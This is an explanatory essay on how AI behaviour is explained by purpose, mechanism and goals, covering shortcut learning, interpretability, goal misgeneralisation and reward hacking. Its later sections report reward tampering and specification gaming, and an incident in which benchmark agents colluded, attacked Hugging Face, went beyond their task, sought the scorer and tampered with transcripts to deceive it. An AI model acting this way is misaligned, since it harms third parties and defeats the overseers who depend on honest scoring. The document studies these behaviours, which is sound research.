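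At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training objective rewards all of these equally, much as catching flies and catching small dark things were equally good for Fodor's frog. Standard testing doesn't reveal which rule a system has learned, because developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, where the same coincidences hold. In this example the architecture determined which rule the network learned. The network connected every pixel to every unit of the next layer, so it could easily use position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

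In a more serious case, a classifier for pneumonia did well on X-ray scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Suppose that 80 per cent of 1,000 scans from one hospital show pneumonia, and 10 per cent of 1,000 scans from another. A classifier that labels every scan from the first hospital as pneumonia and every scan from the second as healthy correctly labels 800 of the first and 900 of the second, so it is 85 per cent accurate without using any information about the patients' lungs.

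Someone who knew only that the classifier was for detecting pneumonia would have expected it to work in another hospital. That prediction failed because the designers' purpose influenced training only through the labels, and the classifier could match the labels by using the shortcut. Predicting from the training objective would have been safer but much less informative. One could have expected the classifier to do well on scans similar to those it was trained on, but not known which similarities mattered.

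### Counting legs in altered pictures

More recent experiments can compare a prediction from the intended function with one from the likely shortcut. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed something normal, such as a cat with one tail, and the other showed the same thing with an unusual number of parts, such as a cat with three tails. The models had to count those parts.

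One observer might assume that the models count what is in the picture, and another that they recognise the animal and recall the usual number. Both predict the same answer for the normal pictures, where the usual number is correct. The models gave that answer in 91.6 per cent of cases, so these pictures provide no evidence about which observer is right.

The models gave the correct number for 49.5 per cent of the altered pictures, the usual number for 39.1 per cent and some other number for 11.4 per cent. People were right about 97.5 per cent of the same pictures, so the parts were easy to see. The observer who assumed the models were counting predicted their answers better overall than the one who assumed recall, but neither predicted them well.

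The models' errors were much more predictable than their successes, and 77 per cent of the errors were the usual number. The test was multiple choice with four options, so random errors would have produced the usual number about a third of the time if it was always one of the three wrong options. When the models completed a sentence in their own words instead, the usual number still made up about 74 per cent of the errors. Recall was also the better prediction when the researchers had removed a part from the picture. The models gave the usual number in about two thirds of those cases, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when the researchers had added parts.

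These general-purpose models were not trained only to count, so this is shortcut learning in a looser sense than the X-ray case. Alzahrani and colleagues did find signs that the models were using recognition as a shortcut. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the animal harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture.

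Reasoning may not remove the influence of familiar answers. Alzahrani and colleagues normally switched reasoning off, and when they switched it on in four of the models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had tested five models, including three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All five answered every question about unmodified pictures correctly. On altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, their average accuracy was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of their answers were the familiar wrong ones that the researchers had specified beforehand. On some of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40 per cent, then fell as reasoning grew longer still.

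The two sets of pictures differ too much for the higher scores of 2026 to count as progress. Neither experiment tested the predictions in *Embers of Autoregression*, but the mistakes are what one would expect if output probability strongly influenced the answers, since "two" is a much more probable answer than "three" to a question about a chicken's legs. On this evidence, the pattern has not disappeared. It shrank in o1 for rare tasks with a clear procedure but remained for improbable answers, and it appears strongly in answers about pictures that contradict what is usually true. The picture experiments don't show whether the latest models still decode improbable sentences less accurately.

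### Near the training data and far from it

Knowing a system's training objective is most useful for predicting where its errors will cluster, provided that the observer also knows roughly what the training data contained. The observer can predict, for example, that a rare task will be harder for the system than a common one of the same complexity, and can sometimes predict which wrong answer it will give. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models are incapable of them, and found that better prompts could raise the scores considerably.

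Even comparative predictions can fail. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in the web text the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's actual training data may have had different proportions of these shifts. That is reasonable, but it also shows how easy it is to explain away a failed prediction when the training data are secret.

Knowing the training objective is less helpful when a system is far from its training data. When GPT-4 decoded rot-13 messages wrongly, its answers were usually close to the right ones, differing by an average of 3.4 single-letter changes. With a shift of 10, which is rare, the average was 68.4, and some answers had nothing to do with the message, including one that was the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The theory explains why a model that can't read the cipher might fall back on famous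 text, but it could not have predicted which text GPT-4 would produce.

The simplest version of the theory, that GPT-4 generally prefers common words, cannot explain some other errors. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about the political climate influencing a decision, written in a cipher with a shift of 2, it wrote about a "decryption" and a programming language instead. "Decryption" is a less common word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute this mistake to the instructions, which had mentioned ciphers. Their explanation also fits a system trained to continue text, but they worked it out after seeing the errors.

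Knowing the training objective helps a developer decide which shortcuts to test for. The developer can ask which features of the data would have served the objective as well as the intended one, and then collect examples in which those features and the intended one would give different answers, such as scans from another hospital or stars in a different corner. This only works for features that somebody thinks of. The training objective also doesn't reveal how a model uses the information it has. For example, Alzahrani and colleagues found that the internal activity of their models partly contained the evidence needed for the right count, and that the models gave less weight to the relevant parts of the picture when they answered with the usual number instead.

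## How does explaining by purpose differ from explaining by mechanism?

Someone who knows how developers train vision-language models can explain why "two" is a likely answer to a question about a three-legged chicken. But they need a mechanistic explanation to find out which parts of the model produce that answer and what would happen if a researcher altered one of them.

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that produce a behaviour, what each part does, and how their organisation leads to the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take this definition from Carl Craver and other philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience. They contrast mechanistic explanations with statements that only redescribe the behaviour. For example, a language model predicts tokens by multiplying matrices whether its answer is right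 or wrong, so this fact can't explain why some answers are right and others wrong. Millière and Buckner call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to think that such statements settle what a model can do.

To find out what a part does, researchers have to intervene on it, which means changing it and observing the result. Millière and Buckner use an account of causation on which one variable directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second, or its probability, while everything else stayed fixed. Observation alone is weaker evidence. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as grammatical number off a model's internal activity, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information. Similarly, a sensitive enough device might recover a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond, even though nothing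 in the pond uses that information.

One common intervention is activation patching. Researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace the activity of one component with the saved activity. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Berlin", that component carries information that the model uses to choose the city. Researchers can repeat this for many components to find which ones affect the answer.

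### Studying networks like organisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for mechanisms inside trained neural networks. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They recommend decomposition, which divides a behaviour into simpler tasks; localisation, which assigns each task to a part of the system; and recomposition, which rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned about it.

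Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies pictures. They found neurons that responded to curves and traced their connections back to the picture. Neurons in the earliest layers respond to edges, and later ones combine these into lines and then into curves. To check whether the curve neurons were responding only to a limited set of curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One researcher then set the parameters of a network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded much as the trained circuit did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe.

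Kästner and Crook regard rebuilding the circuit as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. On its own, the rebuilt circuit shows only that these steps are enough to detect curves, since other steps might produce similar responses. The case is strong because the researchers had also traced the connections in the trained network.

Kästner and Crook also expect mechanistic explanations to help people predict failures. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text from the internet, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. But someone who knew the training objective might have suspected the same weakness, because on the internet a picture that contains the word "phone" often has a caption about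 phones. Finding these neurons confirmed that CLIP does use written words as a shortcut.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same three activities and applies them to language models as well. A single neuron is often a poor unit of explanation because it may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore divided the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns, called features, for things such as legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. A human evaluator, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, found the features much easier to interpret. Activating a feature also changed the model's output predictably.

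### One behaviour explained in three ways

Suppose a language model receives the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and gives "sat" a high probability as the next word. Olsson and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of two attention heads, which are components of the self-attention mechanism. Millière and Buckner describe this circuit step by step.

The first head is in an early layer. At each word it stores which word came immediately before, so at "sat" it stores "cat". The second head, which researchers call an induction head, is in a later layer. When the model reaches the second "cat", this head compares "cat" with the stored words and finds a match at "sat". It then copies "sat" to the current position, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

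This explanation predicts the effects of changing a part. If researchers replaced the stored "cat" with "dog", the model should become less likely to continue "The cat" with "sat" and more likely to continue "The dog" that way. A rival mechanistic explanation is that the model has memorised how often "sat" follows "cat" in its training text. Both explanations fit the example, but only the circuit would complete a repeated pair of nonsense words. According to Millière and Buckner, these circuits do work on unfamiliar strings.

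The functional explanation is that the circuit is for predicting repeated text. Writing often repeats itself, so completing repetitions lowers the loss, and training tends to preserve a circuit that does this. The explanation by belief and goal is that the model believes this cat sits and wants to continue the passage sensibly.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Evidence that would refute it | Intervention it suggests |
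|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | How does the model arrive at "sat"? | Changing the stored word makes no difference to the prediction | Edit or disable one of the heads |
| Function | Why does the model contain this circuit? | The circuit forms just as readily when the training text contains no repetition | Change the training text |
| Belief and goal | Why is "sat" a sensible choice, given the passage? | The model still chooses "sat" when the passage gives good reason to expect another word | Change the passage |

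The evidence in the last row can come from a passage where the belief explanation and the circuit predict different words, such as "The cat sat on the mat. A dog burst in and every animal fled. The cat". The circuit still makes "sat" more likely, but an agent that followed the story would expect a word such as "ran". Many other components of a large model affect its choice, so one can't predict the word from this circuit alone. If the model did produce "sat", an observer could keep the belief explanation by supposing that the model only wants to repeat itself, but this would add nothing to the description of the circuit.

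The belief explanation of simple repetition fails the test Bennett proposed for the thermostat, because one mechanical explanation covers every case. A belief explanation would be more useful if a model used different circuits to continue many different stories sensibly, because no single circuit would then explain what the cases had in common.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its input and output, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementational level describes how a physical system carries out that procedure.

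At the computational level, a model with an induction circuit predicts the next word on the assumption that text repeats itself. At the algorithmic level, where Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability, it stores, matches and copies words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify the implementational level with the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. They point out that researchers know nearly everything about this level and still don't understand the networks.

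Dennett's intentional, design and physical stances don't match Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels one-to-one, because the design stance applies at more than one level. At the computational level, one can say that a cash register adds prices, and why addition is the right operation for a shop, without treating the register as a rational agent with beliefs. This description belongs to the design stance, and so does an engineer's prediction from a circuit diagram, which is much closer to the implementational level.

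The physical stance doesn't match Marr's implementational level either. An observer needs the physical stance to predict what a computer will do when its chips overheat, whereas an implementational description explains how working chips carry out the algorithm. The two schemes also have different uses, since Marr wanted all three descriptions of the same system, while Dennett's observer chooses whichever stance gives good enough predictions for the least effort.

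McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, finds Marr's division into three levels promising but misleading, even for its own purpose. One difficulty, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, is that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another may explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Similarly, matching words is one step in the induction circuit, but a researcher can also ask how the attention head does it.

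### Are functional explanations unfinished mechanistic ones?

Mechanistic explanations already refer to functions. For example, calling a component a "curve detector" describes it by its role function. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers cannot determine a component's role without studying the behaviour it contributes to.

The word "detector" may also imply a standard of correctness. Millière and Buckner give three conditions that philosophers commonly set for internal activity to represent a feature. The activity must carry information about the feature, affect the model's behaviour in a task-relevant way, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. A probe can provide evidence for the first condition and an intervention for the second. The third requires a distinction between correct and incorrect activity, which an etiological or deployment function could supply.

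Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are unfinished mechanistic explanations. A functional analysis divides a capacity into simpler ones, such as storing, matching and copying words, without specifying all the structures that have them. They call such an analysis a mechanism sketch, and filling in the missing structures makes it a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

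The philosopher Sergio Barberis distinguishes two claims that this argument attacks, that functional and mechanistic explanations are different kinds and that they are independent of each other. They can be independent only if they are different, so Piccinini and Craver attack their independence by denying that they differ. Their opponents could give up independence and still hold that the two kinds differ.

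Rabiza concludes that functional analyses of neural networks are mechanism sketches. On Craver's strict standard, a complete explanation includes every relevant part, down to the physical ones. A network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware, and its "neurons" are usually numbers in a matrix. Rabiza considers a sketch sufficient unless the hardware itself affects the result, for example because a self-driving car's processor is too slow. By Craver's standard, the explanation of "sat" by two attention heads is a sketch too, since it leaves out the chips. Incompleteness therefore doesn't distinguish explanations by function from those researchers ordinarily call mechanistic.

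Defenders of functional explanation reply that it is independent of mechanistic explanation. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) objects to treating psychological models as mechanistic, noting that they differ from neuroscientific models in their basic concepts, the phenomena they explain and the methods that test them. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* makes the dispute depend on what a task is. If one can specify a task without mentioning any mechanism, analyzing the task is different from explaining the mechanism that performs it.

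Many mechanisms can also serve one function. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after twelve. A program could calculate this by adding the numbers and subtracting twelve, or by looking up the answer in a table. Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on sums of this kind, with a prime number instead of twelve, and Millière and Buckner describe the method the networks learned. The networks convert each number into a rotation and combine the rotations. On a clock face, nine hours is 270 degrees and five hours is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. The statement that a system is for adding hours covers all three methods and remains true if a developer replaces one with another.

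The same experiment shows that such a statement leaves out how the networks learned to add. Early in training, they had memorised the sums in their training data and did badly on new ones. The circuit for rotations then formed gradually, while the scores on new sums stayed low. Those scores rose abruptly at the end, when a training rule that shrinks parameters had removed the memorised answers. An observer who knew only the networks' function and scores would have thought they learned to add all at once.

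The defenders' reply is convincing for explanations of what the whole system does and why that is useful, but less so for explanations that break its work into steps. The claim that a model stores, matches and copies words is false if the model uses memorised pairs instead, even if its output is the same. Researchers can test such a claim with causal abstraction, which Millière and Buckner also describe. They match each variable in the functional analysis, such as "the preceding word", with some of the network's internal activity. Then they make corresponding changes to both and check whether the results agree.

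Etiological functions are also a problem for the mechanism-sketch argument. A researcher could know everything about how the finished induction circuit works without knowing whether training preserved it because text repeats itself. To find out, the researcher would have to study how training changed the network. Training is a mechanism too, but a different one from the circuit that now produces "sat".

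### Topological explanations

Some explanations of a neural network mention neither its purpose nor the steps by which its parts produce a result. In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) examines explanations that draw on topology, the mathematical study of properties that survive stretching and bending. In network science, the word also covers patterns of connection. Following the philosopher Daniel Kostić, Rabiza requires of such an explanation that the system have a topological property, that a different property would have led to a different outcome, and that citing the property answer why the outcome occurred.

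In an example from Olah, a network has to separate two classes of points on a line. Class A is in the middle, from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Each unit's output only rises or only falls as its input increases, so if every hidden layer has just one unit, the same is true of the whole network's output along the line. A cut-off on that output divides the line in one place, but separating A from B requires two divisions. With two units in a layer, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to A if only the first is on.

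This explains the one-unit network's failure without tracing any signal through it. A defender of mechanistic explanation could object that adding a unit is an intervention on a part. Rabiza accepts that the causal structure and the topology coincide in such a small network, but maintains that the topology explains the failure. That seems right here, because the network fails whatever its parameters are. The argument doesn't guarantee that a two-unit network will succeed, since training still has to find suitable parameters.

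For larger networks, the evidence is less conclusive. Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the first-layer filters of trained image classifiers tend to form a loop. The filters detect edges at different angles, and turning an edge far enough brings it back to where it started. Networks with a clearer loop did better on new data. The researchers then fixed this layer to an ideal loop and trained the other layers on handwritten digits. These networks recognised digits from a different collection, SVHN, better than networks whose first layer was random or learned freely. This shows that adding the loop helps, but the researchers didn't test removing it from a trained network.

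Corneanu and colleagues used topological measures of a network's internal activity to estimate its accuracy without test data, with errors between 4.6 and 8.45 per cent. This is useful for prediction, but a correlation doesn't show that a different topology would have changed the accuracy. Rabiza therefore classifies many such results as candidate explanations.

### Can people understand the mechanisms?

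One reason to look for topological explanations is that large networks may be too interconnected to divide into parts. Rabiza warns that each component's function may depend on so many other components that the combinations become unmanageable, and that success with toy models doesn't guarantee success with large ones. Kästner and Crook reply that systems can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers will have to try dividing a network to find out how far they can. If people lack the concepts to describe what they find, they can invent new ones, as biologists have done.

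GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers don't need to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. How much this helps depends on how much of a large model consists of such patterns, and researchers can't determine that from a few well-understood circuits.

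Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the assumption behind mechanistic interpretability as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to cases that weren't in their training data. Such a network must have learned regularities in its data, which make it possible to describe its behaviour briefly. But people can't always understand a brief description. A compressed computer file, to use their example, is shorter than the original but not obviously any easier to understand. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true, which doesn't show that it is true.

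Ayonrinde and Jaburi also maintain that a model's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a single ideal explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not just its output, match the model's at each layer. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so controlling a model's output might require a different decomposition from detecting deception. For the same reason, they reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 charge that the field is reductionist, since a mechanism can consist of large parts as well as small ones.

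This disagreement matters less than it may seem for testing an explanation. Two decompositions can both be correct if they describe the same network at different levels of detail. But if one implies that changing the stored word will change the prediction and the other implies it won't, at least one is wrong, and researchers can find out which by making the change.

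## Does a system trained for a goal have that goal?

People often say that a system trained to win points wants points, or that a chatbot trained on people's approval wants approval. Both claims move from the design stance to the intentional stance and imply predictions about what the system will do in situations its training didn't cover.

### What reward does during training

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. As Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), it doesn't follow that the finished system tries to maximise that number. His argument depends on what the reward does during training. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods of the relevant kind, adjusts a network's parameters after each action by this rule:

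change in parameters = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the network took, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that action, and R is the reward that followed. ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α is a small number that sets the step size. A reward of 10 moves the parameters ten times as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. The training procedure uses R, but the network doesn't have to receive R as an input or contain anything that keeps track of it.

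Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would have to choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. He argues that agents would not come to value reward this way. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, and a new network has no representation of reward to act on, so other tendencies, such as going towards pizza, would form first. People likewise come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

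*Making the “stance” explicit* uses Turner's essay as an example of moving carelessly between stances. Training favours behaviour that earns high reward, but this doesn't directly imply that the agent has reward as its goal, or any goal at all.

The argument covers fewer systems than its title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly without building a model of its consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This reply is most convincing for systems that plan. If a system predicts how much reward each possible plan would bring and carries out the plan with the highest prediction, reward guides its choices as a goal would. Turner's argument from ignorance is also weaker for language models,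 because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has conceded this and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

The reply shows that some systems may well aim at reward. It doesn't show that a system wants reward because it was trained to get it, since the evidence about the planner comes from how it chooses rather than how it was trained. A planner also has to rely on its own predictions of reward, which can be wrong in new situations.

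### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what trained agents pursue when the situation changes. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the levels varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising moves, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then placed the coin at random in spots the character could reach.

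The agent still played competently. It avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than the intended reward. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or dying. The stances lead to different predictions once the coin has moved:

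| Basis of the prediction | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stance: the state of the computer's circuits | The exact next move, if anyone could do the calculation | Correct in principle |
| Design stance: the designers' purpose | The agent collects the coin | Usually wrong |
| Design stance: what earned reward in training | The agent goes to the coin or to the right | Undecided |
| Intentional stance: it wants the coin | The agent turns aside for the coin | Usually wrong |
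| Intentional stance: it wants to go right | The agent avoids obstacles and passes the coin | Usually correct |

An observer who infers the agent's desires from its purpose, as Dennett recommends, will ascribe a desire for the coin and make the wrong prediction. To ascribe the correct desire, the observer would need to have seen the agent play with the coin moved, or to have guessed that going right was easier to learn. The intentional stance was still useful, because an observer who treated the agent's behaviour as a simple breakdown would not have expected the agent to keep avoiding obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

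The agent's goal might have been to reach the end wall rather than to go right, since the coin had always been beside that wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, which is strong evidence that its goal was to go right.

The training method, PPO, also used a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Training then strengthens actions that turn out better than the critic expected. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the level had a permeable wall, they were highest just before the agent passed through it. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the agent learned to go right and the critic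 learned to associate the wall with reward. A planner that relied on this critic would have headed for the wall, so building a system to maximise predicted reward would not have given it the goal of reaching the coin.

A moving character will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the success rate alone doesn't show what the agent was pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. The agent may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin, but the coin was not what mainly guided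 it.

Langosco and colleagues largely prevented the failure by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. A rough calculation shows why this could help. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that goes right and an agent that seeks the coin can both earn 10 per level, so the reward doesn't favour either. If 2 per cent of the coins are elsewhere and the first agent happens to touch half of those, it earns an average of 9.9. This disadvantage is small, but it recurs over many levels of training. Rohin Shah and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

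Sometimes the designers' purpose is itself unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. The training rewards didn't distinguish between those two goals.

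These older experiments used small networks in simple games, and their percentages are no guide to how often current language models pursue the wrong goal. They remain useful because the researchers knew the reward exactly and could change one feature of the game at a time.

### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers studying language models have paid more attention to reward hacking, a term that covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, then tests the program on three lists. The model could write a program that only stores the three correct answers, which would pass the tests but couldn't sort any other list. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it.

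Turner maintains that nearly all the reward hacking seen in language models is specification gaming. He found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) cut corners quite often. But in an earlier experiment, where Anthropic gradually trained a model towards tampering with its own reward, the model tampered in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence against a general desire for reward, though a model could choose every ordinary action for the sake of reward without ever tampering.

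A model's written reasoning may not settle the matter. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees at least four possible explanations. The model may mean only that it wants to do well, it may be repeating what it has read about AI systems, it may want the reward as a means to something else, or it may want the reward for its own sake. He proposes a behavioural test that gives the model a clear choice between a higher reward and completing the task. A reward optimiser would choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across many kinds of task, without being told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

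The reward may also differ from what people want before training starts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. A company might reward a support chatbot for short conversations because customers usually leave quickly once their problem is solved. A chatbot that wanted exactly what the company rewarded could satisfy its goal by getting rid of customers. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the reward was correct but the agent still came to treat a means as an end. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

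### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators then had to explain why hundreds of agents had behaved in ways their designers did not want. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar organisation. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

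Each agent's task was to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a target program. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. According to the benchmark's makers, the specified weakness cannot be exploited in about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

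METR had AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they found for joining. They labelled 97 of the 100 as wanting access to the program that scored the tasks, or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Other labels included a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials (66), opportunistic exploration (44), an assignment from another agent (25) and helping other agents (21).

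These counts don't show which of the two most common motives was the main one, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels. When METR's analysis agent picked a main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The agents' circumstances also support the scorer explanation. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they could not expect to find a legitimate solution. They had also worked out, within hours of contacting one another, how to produce the correct flags by cheating.

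A false belief kept the agents from simply submitting those flags. After reading the research paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags and to fail them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the flags would have passed. Dennett requires a special explanation for a false belief, and here the explanation is that the agents had read the paper. A desire to pass, combined with this false belief, explains why agents that already had the answers spent days looking for information about the scorer, which the training objective alone would hardly explain.

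METR also asked whom the agents wanted to deceive. The agents' stated reasons for tampering with their transcripts were always about the automated scorer, and a search of all the transcripts found only rare and weak signs of wanting to evade detection by people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary with the same title as the full report, gives the example of an agent putting a misleading description on malicious code as typical of the most severe cases. Whom the agents wanted to deceive matters for predicting what they would do elsewhere, since an agent that only wants to fool a scorer may behave quite differently when nothing is scoring it.

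METR was confident that the agents often knew the attack was outside their task, because they wrote this in their reasoning. It was much less sure about their motives. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. The model that did most of the reading had also taken part in the attack, since about 5 per cent of the agents ran on it, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had presented some of the evidence misleadingly. Turner's doubts about written reasoning apply here too, although METR could also compare what the agents wrote with what they did.

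One of the investigators published a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This is plausible if completing the task means getting a pass from the scorer. It can't mean doing what the instructions asked, because the agents knew they had to use the specified weakness. The reader's explanation also doesn't easily explain why some agents risked or ended their own attempts to gather information for others. Some of these agents thought they could no longer pass, so they may have had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But many agents also shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks.

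Training may explain this willingness to help. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate this because the agreed scope excluded how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a full inquiry would add, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. Without such an inquiry, nobody can say whether training rewarded the desire to satisfy a scorer or produced it as a by-product. The incident also doesn't show that the agents were reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because those with impossible tasks never had the choice between completing the task and getting the score.

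### Whose goal is it?

OpenAI set the agents' tasks, and the scorer mattered to the agents only because of those tasks. One can therefore argue that an AI agent has no goals of its own. On this view, people give the agent an end, and it works out the means, which matter only because the end does. The end belongs to the people who set it, so all the goals that follow from it do too.

This argument relies on a distinction between derived and original intentionality. An encyclopedia is about the world only because people write and use it for that purpose, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. Fodor and the philosopher John Searle hold that human thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes, and that artefacts never have it. Dennett argued against them in a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*.

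Dennett began with the device in an American vending machine that accepts quarters. It sometimes mistakenly accepts a worthless metal disc. Now suppose somebody moves it to Panama, where for years quarter-balboa coins were struck from the same stock as American quarters, so the machine can't tell them apart. The device works as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Following Millikan, Dennett thought this is true from the first coin if the machine's new owner selected it to detect balboas, but that if it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa would mean nothing.

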